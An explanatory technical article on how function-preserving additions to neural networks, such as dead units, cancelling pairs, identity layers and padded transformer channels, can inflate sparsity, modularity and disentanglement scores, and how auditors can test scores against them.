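# Inert structure that inflates structural interpretability scores, and how to test for it

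## What structural scores measure, and what makes a part of a network inert

Reading a neural network's parameters one at a time reveals almost nothing about how it produces its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm the network uses. They have no direct measure of how understandable a network is, so they often measure its structure instead, such as how many of its connections are missing, how well it splits into modules, or how cleanly its internal variables match known properties of the data. A structural interpretability score, or structural score, is a number computed from a network's weights, graph or internal variables and used as a proxy for how interpretable the network is.

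Such a score can change while the computation stays the same. If sparsity is the share of weights that equal zero, a network with six nonzero weights and no others has a sparsity of 0 percent. Suppose two units are added, each with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all zero. The network now has twelve weights, half of them zero, so its sparsity is 50 percent. Adding ten such units instead would raise it to 83 percent, and adding a hundred would raise it to 98 percent. The network still gives the same output for every input, and anyone trying to understand it still has the same six nonzero weights to interpret.

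Padding (the addition of parts that do no work) is harder to spot in a large network than two rows of zeros in a six-weight network, partly because it can happen without anyone intending it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most of their weights held at zero, and reported that their training procedure leaves many dead neurons.

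Few papers study this problem by name. The available evidence comes from work on pruning (deleting weights from a network to shrink it), graph clustering, disentanglement, circuits and network equivalence. In much of that work, researchers had to remove the inert parts before they could measure what they wanted.

### The XOR network

The six-weight network computes XOR ("exclusive or"): its output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, use it as their first worked example. With inputs x1 and x2 and output y, it is:

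```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

h1, h2 and y are units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, its bias. The hidden units h1 and h2 then apply ReLU (the rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Units that operate in parallel form a layer, so h1 and h2 make up one hidden layer and y is the output layer. The six weights are the four 1s on the inputs to h1 and h2, which the formulas omit, and the 1 and −2 on the inputs to y. The only nonzero bias is the −1 in h2.

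| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts how many inputs are 1. The unit h2 is 0 unless both inputs are 1. The output is h1 minus twice h2, so when both inputs are 1, it is 0 instead of 2.

The same network is also a graph, with five nodes (two inputs, two hidden units, one output) and an edge for each weight. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) builds its graphs this way and gives each edge the absolute value of its weight. Such a graph contains no biases and no information about the data. The units h1 and h2 have identical incoming edges, and on the input side they differ only in h2's bias of −1. If that bias were −2, h2 would never rise above 0 on any of the four inputs. The network would then output 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are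 1, so it would no longer compute XOR, but its graph would be the same.

### What the scores try to capture

Sparsity is meant to make a network easier to interpret by leaving fewer connections to trace. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, and Gao and colleagues argue that this discourages a network from spreading one concept over many neurons. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand. They compared sparse and dense models of similar overall performance on a set of simple Python tasks, looking in each model for the smallest circuit (the part of the graph that carries out a task) that could still perform the task. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller. One of them, which decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quote, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

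This is decent evidence that training under a sparsity constraint produces simpler mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that a count of zeros measures simplicity. Gao and colleagues instead counted the edges that remained after they pruned the model down to a single task. They conceded that even this count is "only a proxy for interpretability", and then spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check by hand what it did.

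Modularity scores measure how well a network's units divide into groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Filan and colleagues want modular networks in the hope that an analyst can study the groups one at a time and combine the results. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, expected interpretation to become "much easier" for a network that splits into smaller modules, and designed a training method to produce one by penalising long-distance connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning.

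A few stray neurons could give a network a very good structural score. Some of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights scored as almost perfectly separable, apparently because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained until the effect went away because they judged that the score did not reflect most of the network. That decision was sensible, but it relied on their judgment, and an automatic leaderboard would have ranked those networks at the top.

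Structural scores can also understate modularity. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, criticize researchers for usually judging modularity by a proxy, such as which neurons respond to which task, instead of intervening directly. They ablate one part of a network, see which task suffers, then do the same for the other part. In recurrent networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), ablating groups of individual neurons had no selective effect, scoring 0.00 on their index. Ablating combinations of neurons, found by a linear change of coordinates, scored 0.47. So a network can have working modules that do not line up with its individual neurons, and a score that sorts neurons into groups may miss them.

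Disentanglement scores concern the network's internal variables (its codes) more than its wiring. In a disentangled representation, as *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes it, each factor of variation in the data, such as colour, size or shape, has its own distinct subset of neurons. One can then read a factor off its neurons, and perhaps change it without disturbing the others. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for robots, reports three disentanglement scores against seven factors of a robot arm's movement. One of the three, called Modularity, rates how many factors each code carries information about and is unrelated to clusters in a graph.

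Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, reviewed the available disentanglement metrics and concluded that little was known about their assumptions or "what they truly measure". Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, have since worked out some of those assumptions. They found, among other things, that codes made of random noise score higher as the number of codes grows relative to the number of test examples. A high score also doesn't guarantee that concepts can be controlled independently. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, extracted features from two language models and found that the features scored well on disentanglement, but steering with the top feature for one concept often shifted several other concepts.

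All three families rely on the same inference, that because an understandable network would probably be sparse, modular and disentangled, a network with those properties is probably understandable. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion also requires that whatever produced those properties contributes to the network's computation, which people rarely check. Inert structure violates this assumption because it can produce the properties without contributing to the computation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes the more general criticism that the field relies on unverified intuitions about its methods.

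### Three strengths of inertness

Inert structure is any set of units, weights or layers that one can remove, or merge into neighbouring parts, without changing the network's output on a specified set of inputs. The choice of inputs greatly affects which parts count as inert.

The strongest claim covers every input. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, use this standard for pruned networks: an edge is inactive if the output does not depend on its weight for any input whatever. Suppose someone adds to the XOR network a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2), and gives it an outgoing weight of 0. This unit is quite lively. It takes the value 3 on one of the four inputs and 2 on another. But nothing downstream uses it, so it is inert for every input, and an auditor can establish that from the weights alone, without running the network once. (Inert and silent are therefore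 different properties, and a search for units that never switch on would miss this one.)

A weaker claim is that a unit is inert on a stated input domain. Let the added unit be h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and let it feed the output with a weight of 7. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, their sum never exceeds 2, so h3 is always 0 and doesn't affect the output. But inputs of 2 and 1 make h3 equal 1, which shifts the output by 7. The unit is therefore inert only if the domain excludes such inputs. XOR uses only 0 and 1 as inputs, so the claim is effectively proved for that domain. For a language model, the domain might be every text up to some length, which is finite but far too large to test exhaustively, so an auditor needs an argument about the weights to cover it.

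The weakest claim of inertness covers only a test sample, so it can count a rarely used mechanism as inert. Suppose the sample contains three of the four XOR inputs and leaves out the case where both are 1. On that sample h2 is always 0, so deleting it leaves all three outputs correct. h2 is inert by this standard, but the network needs it to compute XOR. Without h2, the network outputs 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1.

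The mistake is easy to catch with four possible inputs, but harder when there are too many to test them all. If one input in a thousand switches a unit on, a test on a thousand random inputs will fail to activate it about 37 percent of the time, and reducing that risk to 5 percent takes about three thousand inputs. Rarer triggers need proportionally larger samples. These figures assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use.

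Some parts of real networks matter only on particular inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from several language models to find out when each one matters. One weight in a sparse model trained on Python code matters at the keywords "import" and "from". Restoring it only at those words undid all the damage from its removal, while restoring it everywhere else undid none. On a sample of code without import lines, this weight would look like padding. Such measurements also have a noise floor. In their experiments, changes in the model's loss below about one millionth were indistinguishable from numerical error, so a finding of no effect meant at most that any effect was too small to measure.

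Some well-known definitions use this weakest level. Leavitt and Morcos count two networks as functionally equivalent when their outputs are identical across a dataset. By that definition, the XOR network and the same network without h2 would be equivalent on the three-row dataset above.

### Nominal and effective scores

A network's nominal score is its score as submitted. Its effective score is its score after the inert structure is removed. For the XOR network with two dead units attached, the nominal sparsity is 50 percent and the effective sparsity is 0 percent.

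A zero weight between two working units also has no effect on the output, but it still belongs in a sparsity score. It marks a connection the network could have had and doesn't, which is what the score should count. If an auditor excluded every zero, no network would count as sparse. The auditor excludes the zeros on a dead unit only because they are excluding the unit itself.

The distinction between the two scores comes from pruning, where the gap can also run in the opposite direction. In an example from Vysogorets and Kempe, pruning removes 11 of a network's 21 edges. Five of the remaining ten have no effect because they attach to neurons that the pruning has cut off. The usual count gives a sparsity of 11/21, or 52 percent, but the share of edges that are either removed or inactive is 16/21, or 76 percent. The gap can be much larger. When they randomly pruned a small image classifier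 to a hundredth of its weights, only about a thousandth of the original weights still had any effect. SynFlow, a pruning algorithm that tends not to leave connections cut off, showed no gap at the same setting, which means that comparisons based on the usual count had favored it.

Their measure doesn't stop padding from inflating the score, though, because it keeps all 21 original edges in the denominator. By the same rule, the padded XOR network would still score 50 percent, since six of its twelve weights are inactive. An effective score that padding can't inflate has to exclude dead units from the count.

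An interpretability score can depend heavily on which weights are included in the denominator. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable short description for about 15 percent of the nonzero weights they tested in a model where about 99 percent of all weights are zero. They regard the zeros as "trivially interpretable" but leave them out of their rates. If they had included the zeros, and if the tested weights were typical, the same model would have scored as more than 99 percent interpretable.

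An effective score is also only as trustworthy as the claim that the removed parts are inert. An auditor who removes every unit that is silent on the three-row sample will delete h2 and report the score of a network that does not compute XOR. Requiring a unit to be inert on every possible input avoids that error but creates another, because ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) would then stay in the network and affect the score, even though it can never fire on a legitimate input. The auditor also can't rely on zero weights to identify useless units. To stop neurons from dying, Gao and colleagues made each one keep at least four nonzero weights where they could, and they suspect that this keeps some irrelevant neurons artificially alive.

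Two networks with the same outputs can deserve different structural scores, because they may compute the same function by different mechanisms, some of them surely easier to follow than others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, searched through its subnetworks, and found many different ones that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Requiring the same score for any two networks with the same outputs is therefore too strict for structural scores. Leavitt and Morcos make that demand of saliency methods, which explain a single output by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered to it. A structural score should, however, stay the same when two dead units are attached to the XOR network.

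## How to add structure without changing what a network computes

An auditor can test whether inert structure inflates a score by adding some to the network and scoring it again. The edits must provably preserve the function the network computes. Researchers developed most such edits to speed up training. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) converted a small trained network into a larger one that computed the same function, then continued training it, instead of training a large network from scratch. In *LEMON*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2023) used this approach to cut the computation needed to train an image classifier by 56.7 percent. An auditor can make the same edits and score the larger network without training it further.

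In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of one term per hidden unit, plus a bias:

```
y = v1*ReLU(w1·x + b1) + v2*ReLU(w2·x + b2) + ... + c
```

Here x is the list of inputs, w1 holds the first unit's incoming weights, b1 is its bias, v1 is its outgoing weight, and c is the output bias. Added units preserve the function if their terms, together with any change to c, sum to zero on every input in the domain. In a deeper network, if the total input to each unit in the next layer stays the same, so does everything after that layer.

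### Units that contribute nothing

The simplest edit, described in the previous section, is to add a unit whose weights and bias are all zero. The unit contributes 0·ReLU(0) = 0.

Setting only the outgoing weight to zero is enough, because zero times anything is zero. This gives an unread unit like the one in the previous section, and its incoming weights can take any values:

```
h3 = ReLU(x1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2 + 0*h3
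```

On inputs between 0 and 1, h3 equals x1, so a disentanglement score could count it as a perfect code for the first input. The auditor could instead set the incoming weights and bias to zero and leave the outgoing weight free. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, describes an earlier widening method that allows either choice. The second choice needs an activation function that outputs 0 when its input is 0. ReLU does this, but the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, outputs 0.5.

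A unit can also have nonzero weights on both sides and still contribute nothing, provided that w·x + b is zero or negative for every input in the domain. ReLU then returns 0, whatever the outgoing weight:

```
y = h1 - 2*h2 + 4*ReLU(-x1 - x2 - 1)
```

With both inputs between 0 and 1, the quantity inside the new ReLU lies between −3 and −1, so the unit is silent. When both inputs are −1, the unit equals 1 and the output rises from 0 to 4, so this edit is valid only on a stated domain. (One slightly negative input won't do it, because the unit switches on only when the inputs sum to less than −1.)

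Constant units don't have this restriction. Suppose a new unit has incoming weights of zero and a bias of 2, so it always equals 2. With an outgoing weight of 3 it adds 6 to every output, and an output bias of −6 takes it away again:

```
y = h1 - 2*h2 + 3*ReLU(0*x1 + 0*x2 + 2) - 6
```

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses the same step in reverse, deleting constant units and adding their contributions to the output bias.

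### Copies that share the work and copies that cancel

To duplicate a unit, the auditor copies its incoming weights and bias, then splits its outgoing weight v into two parts that sum to v. The copies always have the same value h, so together they contribute the original v·h. In the XOR network, h2 has an outgoing weight of −2, which can become −1 and −1:

```
h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - h2 - h3
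```

Net2Net's widening formula does this for a whole layer at once. To widen a layer from n units to q, it first assigns each new unit an old one to copy, and then divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies:

```
g(j) = j                              for j = 1, ..., n
g(j) = a random choice from 1 to n    for j = n+1, ..., q

U_in[k, j]  = W_in[k, g(j)]
U_out[j, m] = W_out[g(j), m] / (number of units i with g(i) = g(j))
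```

W_in[k, j] is the old weight from input k to unit j, W_out[j, m] is the old weight from unit j to unit m of the next layer, and U_in and U_out are their replacements. Duplicating h2, as above, is the case n = 2, q = 3 and g(3) = 2. Chen and colleagues illustrate the formula on a network of the same shape (two inputs, two ReLU units and one output) and also copy the second unit.

In many cases they recommend adding a little noise to the copies, because identical units can otherwise stay identical through further training. The noise makes the larger network only approximately equal to the original. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) still uses the copy-and-divide rule, with noise as an option. An auditor won't train the network further, so should leave the noise out.

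Exact copies are easy to spot, but the split doesn't have to be even. Wang and colleagues give the copies unequal outgoing weights, such as −1.5 and −0.5 for h2, which also lets training separate them without noise. With ReLU, even the incoming weights can differ. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use the fact that ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, h2 becomes two units with different incoming weights:

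```
h2 = ReLU(0.3*x1 + 0.3*x2 - 0.3)
h3 = ReLU(0.7*x1 + 0.7*x2 - 0.7)
y  = h1 - 2*h2 - 2*h3
```

Deleting either of these units alone would change what the network computes. They are inert structure only because they can be merged back into one unit with the computation intact.

Copies can also cancel. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, and their outgoing weights sum to zero, their terms sum to zero on every input:

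```
y = h1 - 2*h2 + 5*ReLU(x1) - 5*ReLU(x1)
```

The auditor can create a cancelling pair by adding an unread unit, duplicating it, and splitting its outgoing weight of 0 into 5 and −5. Painter built a widening method on such pairs because they let the new weights take almost any values. Cancelling pairs are probably the most misleading kind of padding when units are tested one at a time. Removing either unit shifts the output by 5 when x1 is 1, so each looks more important than h1 or h2, but removing both does not change the output.

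### Extra layers and islands

Net2Net also has a formula for adding depth. If a layer computes h = φ(W·h_prev), where φ is the activation function and h_prev the values in the layer before, the formula replaces it with two layers:

```
h = φ(U·φ(W·h_prev)),   with U = I
```

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The replacement is exact if φ(φ(v)) = φ(v) for every v. ReLU meets this condition because its output is never negative, and ReLU leaves numbers that aren't negative unchanged. In the XOR network, the new layer sits between the hidden units and the output:

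```
k1 = ReLU(1*h1 + 0*h2)
k2 = ReLU(0*h1 + 1*h2)
y  = k1 - 2*k2
```

An identity layer for two units adds four weights, two of which are zero. For a layer of 100 units, it adds 10,000 weights, of which 9,900 are zero, so this edit is an easy way to increase sparsity. The auditor can repeat it as often as they like.

The logistic sigmoid fails the condition because it maps 0 to 0.5, then maps 0.5 to about 0.62. Changing the weights can't fix this. To return its input u unchanged, a sigmoid unit would need weights a and b with sigmoid(a·u + b) = u, which means a·u + b = ln(u/(1 − u)) for every u between 0 and 1. That is impossible because the right side is not linear in u. Painter notes that tanh fails too.

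An approximate identity is still possible. If the new sigmoid layer receives 0.01·u, its output is very close to 0.5 + 0.0025·u, and the next layer can subtract 0.5 and multiply by 400. For u between 0 and 1, the error is below 0.00001. Whether that counts as the same function depends on the auditor's stated tolerance.

Skip connections make it possible to add a block without changing what the network computes. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a block that outputs 0 returns x + 0 = x, regardless of the activation functions inside it. The obvious way to get a zero output is to set the block's last weights to zero. Painter uses cancelling pairs instead, so the block needs no zero weights.

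Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by statistics measured on a batch of data, makes it harder to add a layer without changing what the network computes. Chen and colleagues had to run training data through the network to estimate those statistics, then set the new layer's scale and offset to undo the normalisation. The layer is an identity only for the statistics they measured, which is a weaker guarantee than the others in this section.

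An island is a group of units with connections to each other but none to the input or the output. It needs at least two hidden layers, so in the XOR network the auditor adds the identity layer first and then puts one island unit in each hidden layer:

```
a  = ReLU(0*x1 + 0*x2 + 1)
b  = ReLU(0*h1 + 0*h2 + 9*a)
k1 = ReLU(1*h1 + 0*h2 + 0*a)
k2 = ReLU(0*h1 + 1*h2 + 0*a)
y  = k1 - 2*k2 + 0*b
```

The unit a always equals 1 and b always equals 9. Every weight from the island to the rest of the network is zero, so k1, k2 and y receive the same totals as before. The proof doesn't need the weights into the island to be zero, but setting them to zero makes the island a separate piece of the graph, which tends to raise a modularity score. The weight of 9 is arbitrary, and an island can contain as many units and as much internal organisation as the auditor wants.

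### Rescaling

The last edit adds nothing, so it isn't padding, but it can still move a score. For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). The auditor can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, and the two factors cancel. With c = 10 for h2:

```
h2 = ReLU(10*x1 + 10*x2 - 10)
y  = h1 - 0.2*h2
```

Negative values of c don't work, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) writes the rescaling of a whole layer as multiplication by a diagonal matrix with positive entries.

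Rescaling affects any score that uses the sizes of weights, as the graphs of Filan and colleagues do, and any sparsity count that treats small weights as zero. With c = 1,000, the outgoing weight of h2 becomes −0.002. A count with a cutoff of 0.01 treats that connection as missing, even though the network would no longer compute XOR without it.

The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect the function either. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) lists reordering and rescaling as the two function-preserving changes available in every ReLU network. Reordering is a good first check of the scoring code, since a score of the graph's shape shouldn't depend on the units' order.

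Layers without an activation function allow much more than rescaling. In a network with two such layers, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix Q and the second by the inverse of Q leaves the output unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied such networks on a task that places items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden-layer values, plotted as points, form an elephant. A score computed from those hidden values would reflect that shape, even though the task doesn't require it.

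### What the list leaves out

For one kind of network, these edits come close to covering every possible case of padding. Farrugia-Roberts considers networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units and relies on a theorem that Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992. Over all inputs, such a network has more units than its function needs only if at least one of the following is true:

- a unit has an outgoing weight of zero;
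- a unit has incoming weights of zero;
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias;
- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

The edits above produce the first three. The fourth exists because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so a negated copy is as good as a copy.

ReLU networks have another loophole. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that in networks with one hidden layer, only one class of equivalences remains after the immediate ones, and that it comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The paper's example is a pair of three-unit networks that compute the same function, although each unit in one is the mirror image of a unit in the other. The same identity gives a form of padding that none of the eight edits produces:

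```
y = h1 - 2*h2 + ReLU(x1) - ReLU(-x1) - ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(-x1 - 1) + 1
```

The first two new units sum to x1, the other two sum to −(x1 + 1), and the added bias is 1, so the additions total zero. The new units are each active on some inputs, all their outgoing weights are nonzero, and no two are copies of each other.

Deeper networks allow still more ways to change structure without changing the function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of hidden layers, where no sequence of edits to single layers can turn one into the other. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a full description, but only for three-layer networks of a particular narrow shape with typical weights, and says that going further is likely to be substantially harder. Failing one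 of the eight edits is therefore enough to show that padding can move a score, but even if a score passes all eight, an edit that isn't on the list may still move it.

### Transformers and the normalisation trap

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called channels. Attention blocks and feed-forward blocks take turns adding to these channels. Attention blocks consist of several heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks are small networks with one hidden layer. In *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, Gesmundo and Maile (2023) give six ways to enlarge a transformer and prove that each preserves the function the network computes.

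Several of the six edits are the ones used on the XOR network, applied in a new setting. A new feed-forward unit or attention head changes nothing if its outgoing weights are zero, and a new layer changes nothing if both of its blocks output zero. Heads can also be duplicated. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* copies each head whole and divides only the weights of the output projection, the matrix that writes the heads' results back to the channels. Dividing the other weights would change where the head attends.

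Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in their feed-forward blocks, and some of the edits fail there. GELU(−1) is about −0.16, so a unit that would output zero with ReLU can still have a small output with GELU. GELU(c·z) also doesn't equal c·GELU(z).

| Edit | Activation functions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero or unread units | any | all |
| Silent units | ReLU | stated domain only |
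| Constant units | any | all |
| Duplicates, outgoing weight split | any | all |
| Duplicates, incoming weights split | ReLU | all |
| Cancelling pairs | any | all |
| Identity layers | ReLU, or any with a skip connection | all |
| Islands | any | all |
| Rescaling | ReLU | all |

Two other expansions need a correction factor. One is lengthening the "query" and "key" vectors in attention. Attention compares a query with a key and divides the result by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Adding zeros to the keys doesn't change the comparison, but it increases the divisor. If the vectors go from 64 to 128 entries, the existing key weights must be multiplied by √2, or about 1.41, to compensate.

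The other correction is easier to miss. An auditor might expect extra channels that are always zero to be harmless, but each block first normalises its input using all the channels. RMS normalisation, which is common in large language models, divides each channel by the root of the mean square:

```
z_i = g_i * x_i / sqrt(mean of x^2 + epsilon)
```

The gain g_i is a learned weight, and epsilon is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore both, two channels with values 3 and 4 have a mean square of 12.5, whose root is about 3.54, so the normalised values are 0.85 and 1.13. Adding two zero channels halves the mean square to 6.25 and lowers the root to 2.5, so the same two channels become 1.2 and 1.6, about 1.41 times too large.

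To correct for this, Gesmundo and Maile multiply the existing gains by √(h/ĥ), where h is the old number of channels and ĥ the new one. Widening from 512 to 1,024 channels gives a factor of √0.5, or about 0.707.

Their normalisation formula omits epsilon, which real models include. If m is the original mean square, the widened model with corrected gains divides by √(m + 2·epsilon) instead of √(m + epsilon). With an epsilon of one millionth and m = 1, the values shrink by about one part in two million. With m = 0.0001, they shrink by about half a percent, which could well fail an equality test.

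Wang and colleagues remove the error by also multiplying epsilon by the square of the gain factor, which here halves it. If a benchmark's rules don't allow epsilon to change, the auditor can instead multiply by 1.41 everything that the embeddings (the initial channel values) and the blocks write to the channels. This brings the mean square back to m, and with the gains still at 0.707 times their old values, the normalised channels are exactly right. An output layer that reads the channels without normalising them first would need its weights divided by 1.41.

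Layer normalisation, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the channels, which makes added zeros harder to correct for. Channels with values 2 and 4 have a mean of 3. Adding two zeros lowers the mean to 1.5, so the original channels' deviations change from −1 and 1 to 0.5 and 2.5, which no single gain factor can correct. Wang and colleagues instead fill the new channels with the average of the old ones. Subtracting the mean then turns the new channels into zeros, and the same kind of correction to the gains and epsilon makes the result exact. They say an earlier attempt to apply Net2Net to transformers lost exactness because of layer normalisation.

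The factor of 0.707 applies only when the new channels are zeros or averages. When Wang and colleagues double a width, they copy every channel once, which leaves the mean and the mean square unchanged, so the gains need no correction. When they go from 512 to 768 channels, they fill the extra 256 with averages, and the factor is √(512/768), or about 0.82.

An auditor should check what a method from this literature preserves before using it. *SPARKLING* (2026), a method for widening models partway through training, copies the gains without rescaling them. It is designed to keep the channels at their usual size so that training goes smoothly, which doesn't require the function to stay the same.

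Zero channels are easy to spot, but an auditor can disguise them. Rotating a list of numbers doesn't change its mean square, so after folding the gains into the weights that follow, the auditor can rotate all the channels together and undo the rotation wherever a block reads them. Theus and colleagues point out that the rotation can also map the channels into a wider space. Widening a model from 512 to 1,024 channels this way adds 512 dimensions of padding, yet every channel can be nonzero.

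## Testing sparsity scores

### Counting zeros

The simplest sparsity score is the share of weights that equal zero. With k all-zero units attached, at three weights each, the XOR network scores:

```
sparsity = 3k / (6 + 3k)
```

This gives 0 for the original network, 0.67 with 4 dead units and 0.90 with 18. A score of s requires k = 2s/(1 − s) dead units. With 1,998 dead units, the XOR network scores 0.999, about the same as the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

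Adding identity layers also raises the score, but only up to a limit. Each layer adds four weights to the XOR network, two of them zero, so the score approaches 0.5 as the auditor adds more layers. For identity layers of n units, the limit is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 units.

Inert structure can also leave the score unchanged or lower it. Suppose the XOR network has four useless units, for a total of 18 weights. If all the weights of these units are zero, the score is 0.67. If the units are unread, with nonzero incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero, only 4 of the 18 weights are zero and the score is 0.22. If they are silent units such as ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1), with nonzero outgoing weights, the score is 0. All three networks give the same outputs when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

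Nonzero padding makes a sparse network look denser than it is. A network with 1,000 weights, 900 of them zero, has a sparsity of 0.90. Adding silent units with another 1,000 weights, all nonzero, would lower its sparsity to 0.45.

### Direct and effective sparsity

Pruning often produces nonzero inert weights by accident, when it cuts off a neuron but leaves some of its connections in place. Vysogorets and Kempe use "direct sparsity" for the share of connections removed and "effective sparsity" for the share either removed or inactive. In their example with 21 connections, direct sparsity is 11/21 and effective sparsity is 16/21. Pruning researchers often report compression instead, which is the original number of connections divided by the number left. The gap looks larger on that scale, because compression doubles from 21/10 = 2.1 to 21/5 = 4.2 when inactive connections are also counted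 as removed.

LeNet-300-100, the small classifier pruned at random to a hundredth of its weights, recognises handwritten digits. Its direct compression was 100 and its effective compression was about 1,000, so about nine tenths of the surviving weights were inert. A short calculation shows why. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, for a total of 266,200 weights. Each weight survives with probability 0.01.

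A unit in the second hidden layer has 10 outgoing weights and loses all of them with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. That leaves about 10 of the 100 units connected to the output. A unit in the first hidden layer has 100 outgoing weights, but the chance that it keeps at least one leading to those 10 units is about 9 percent. Most of the surviving weights, about 2,350 out of 2,660, are in the first layer, and about 91 percent of them feed units that have no path to the output. Over all three layers, about 250 weights still lie on a path from an input to an output, so the effective compression is about 1,050.

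Other methods also left many inert weights. LAMP, which removes small weights after adjusting for their layer, eventually reached an effective compression ten times its direct compression on every architecture in the comparison. At that point, at least nine in ten of the weights it kept did nothing.

The choice of measure changed which pruning method looked best. On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow clearly beat two gradient-based methods, SNIP and GraSP, when Vysogorets and Kempe plotted accuracy against direct compression. It did worse than both when they plotted accuracy against effective compression. SynFlow prunes over 100 rounds and gives disconnected weights the lowest possible score, so it removes them in the next round. SNIP and GraSP left such weights in place, and direct compression counted them as unpruned. SynFlow's lead shrank on every network tested, though less on purely convolutional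 ones. In those networks, a kernel of several weights links each pair of feature maps, and pruning has to remove the whole kernel to break the link.

Paganini and Forde noticed the problem before Vysogorets and Kempe did. An appendix to their 2020 paper, *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, covers "implicitly pruned" weights, which later pruning has cut off from the output. Training never changes these weights, so they keep their random starting values and look like ordinary weights. When Paganini and Forde counted them as pruned, methods that remove whole units looked competitive with methods that remove single weights.

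The effect can also be tiny. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found that randomly shuffling which weights a method prunes within each layer did not hurt accuracy. They then tested whether this was because shuffling reconnected some stranded weights. It did reconnect some, but at the highest sparsities where pruning after training does not reduce accuracy, the shuffled networks had at most 0.26 percent more connected weights. At the most extreme sparsities they tried, the figure was 3.5 percent. These were standard image classifiers at sparsities between 67 and 98 percent. Direct sparsity seems to be a good enough measure of connectivity in that range, but networks that keep one weight in a thousand are well outside it.

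Effective sparsity still counts the zeros on dead units, and the same experiments by Frankle and colleagues show how much this could matter. At 93.1 percent sparsity, SynFlow had removed 52 percent of the channels in VGG-16, a convolutional network, while pruning the smallest initial weights had removed none. If SynFlow's losses were spread evenly over the layers, about 0.48² = 23 percent of the original weights would run between surviving channels. The network keeps 6.9 percent of its weights, so the surviving part would be only about 70 percent sparse. This figure is rough because the losses were probably uneven, but two networks with the same nominal sparsity can still leave an analyst with very different wiring to read. The SynFlow network might well be easier to read, since it is smaller.

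*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) prunes image classifiers to find the circuit that computes a single feature, and reports sparsity relative to the kernels that are causally connected to that feature. One circuit in the classifier AlexNet has 13 kernels, compared with 12,864 in the original network leading up to the feature. AlexNet's later layers can't influence the feature, so including them would have made the same circuit look even sparser.

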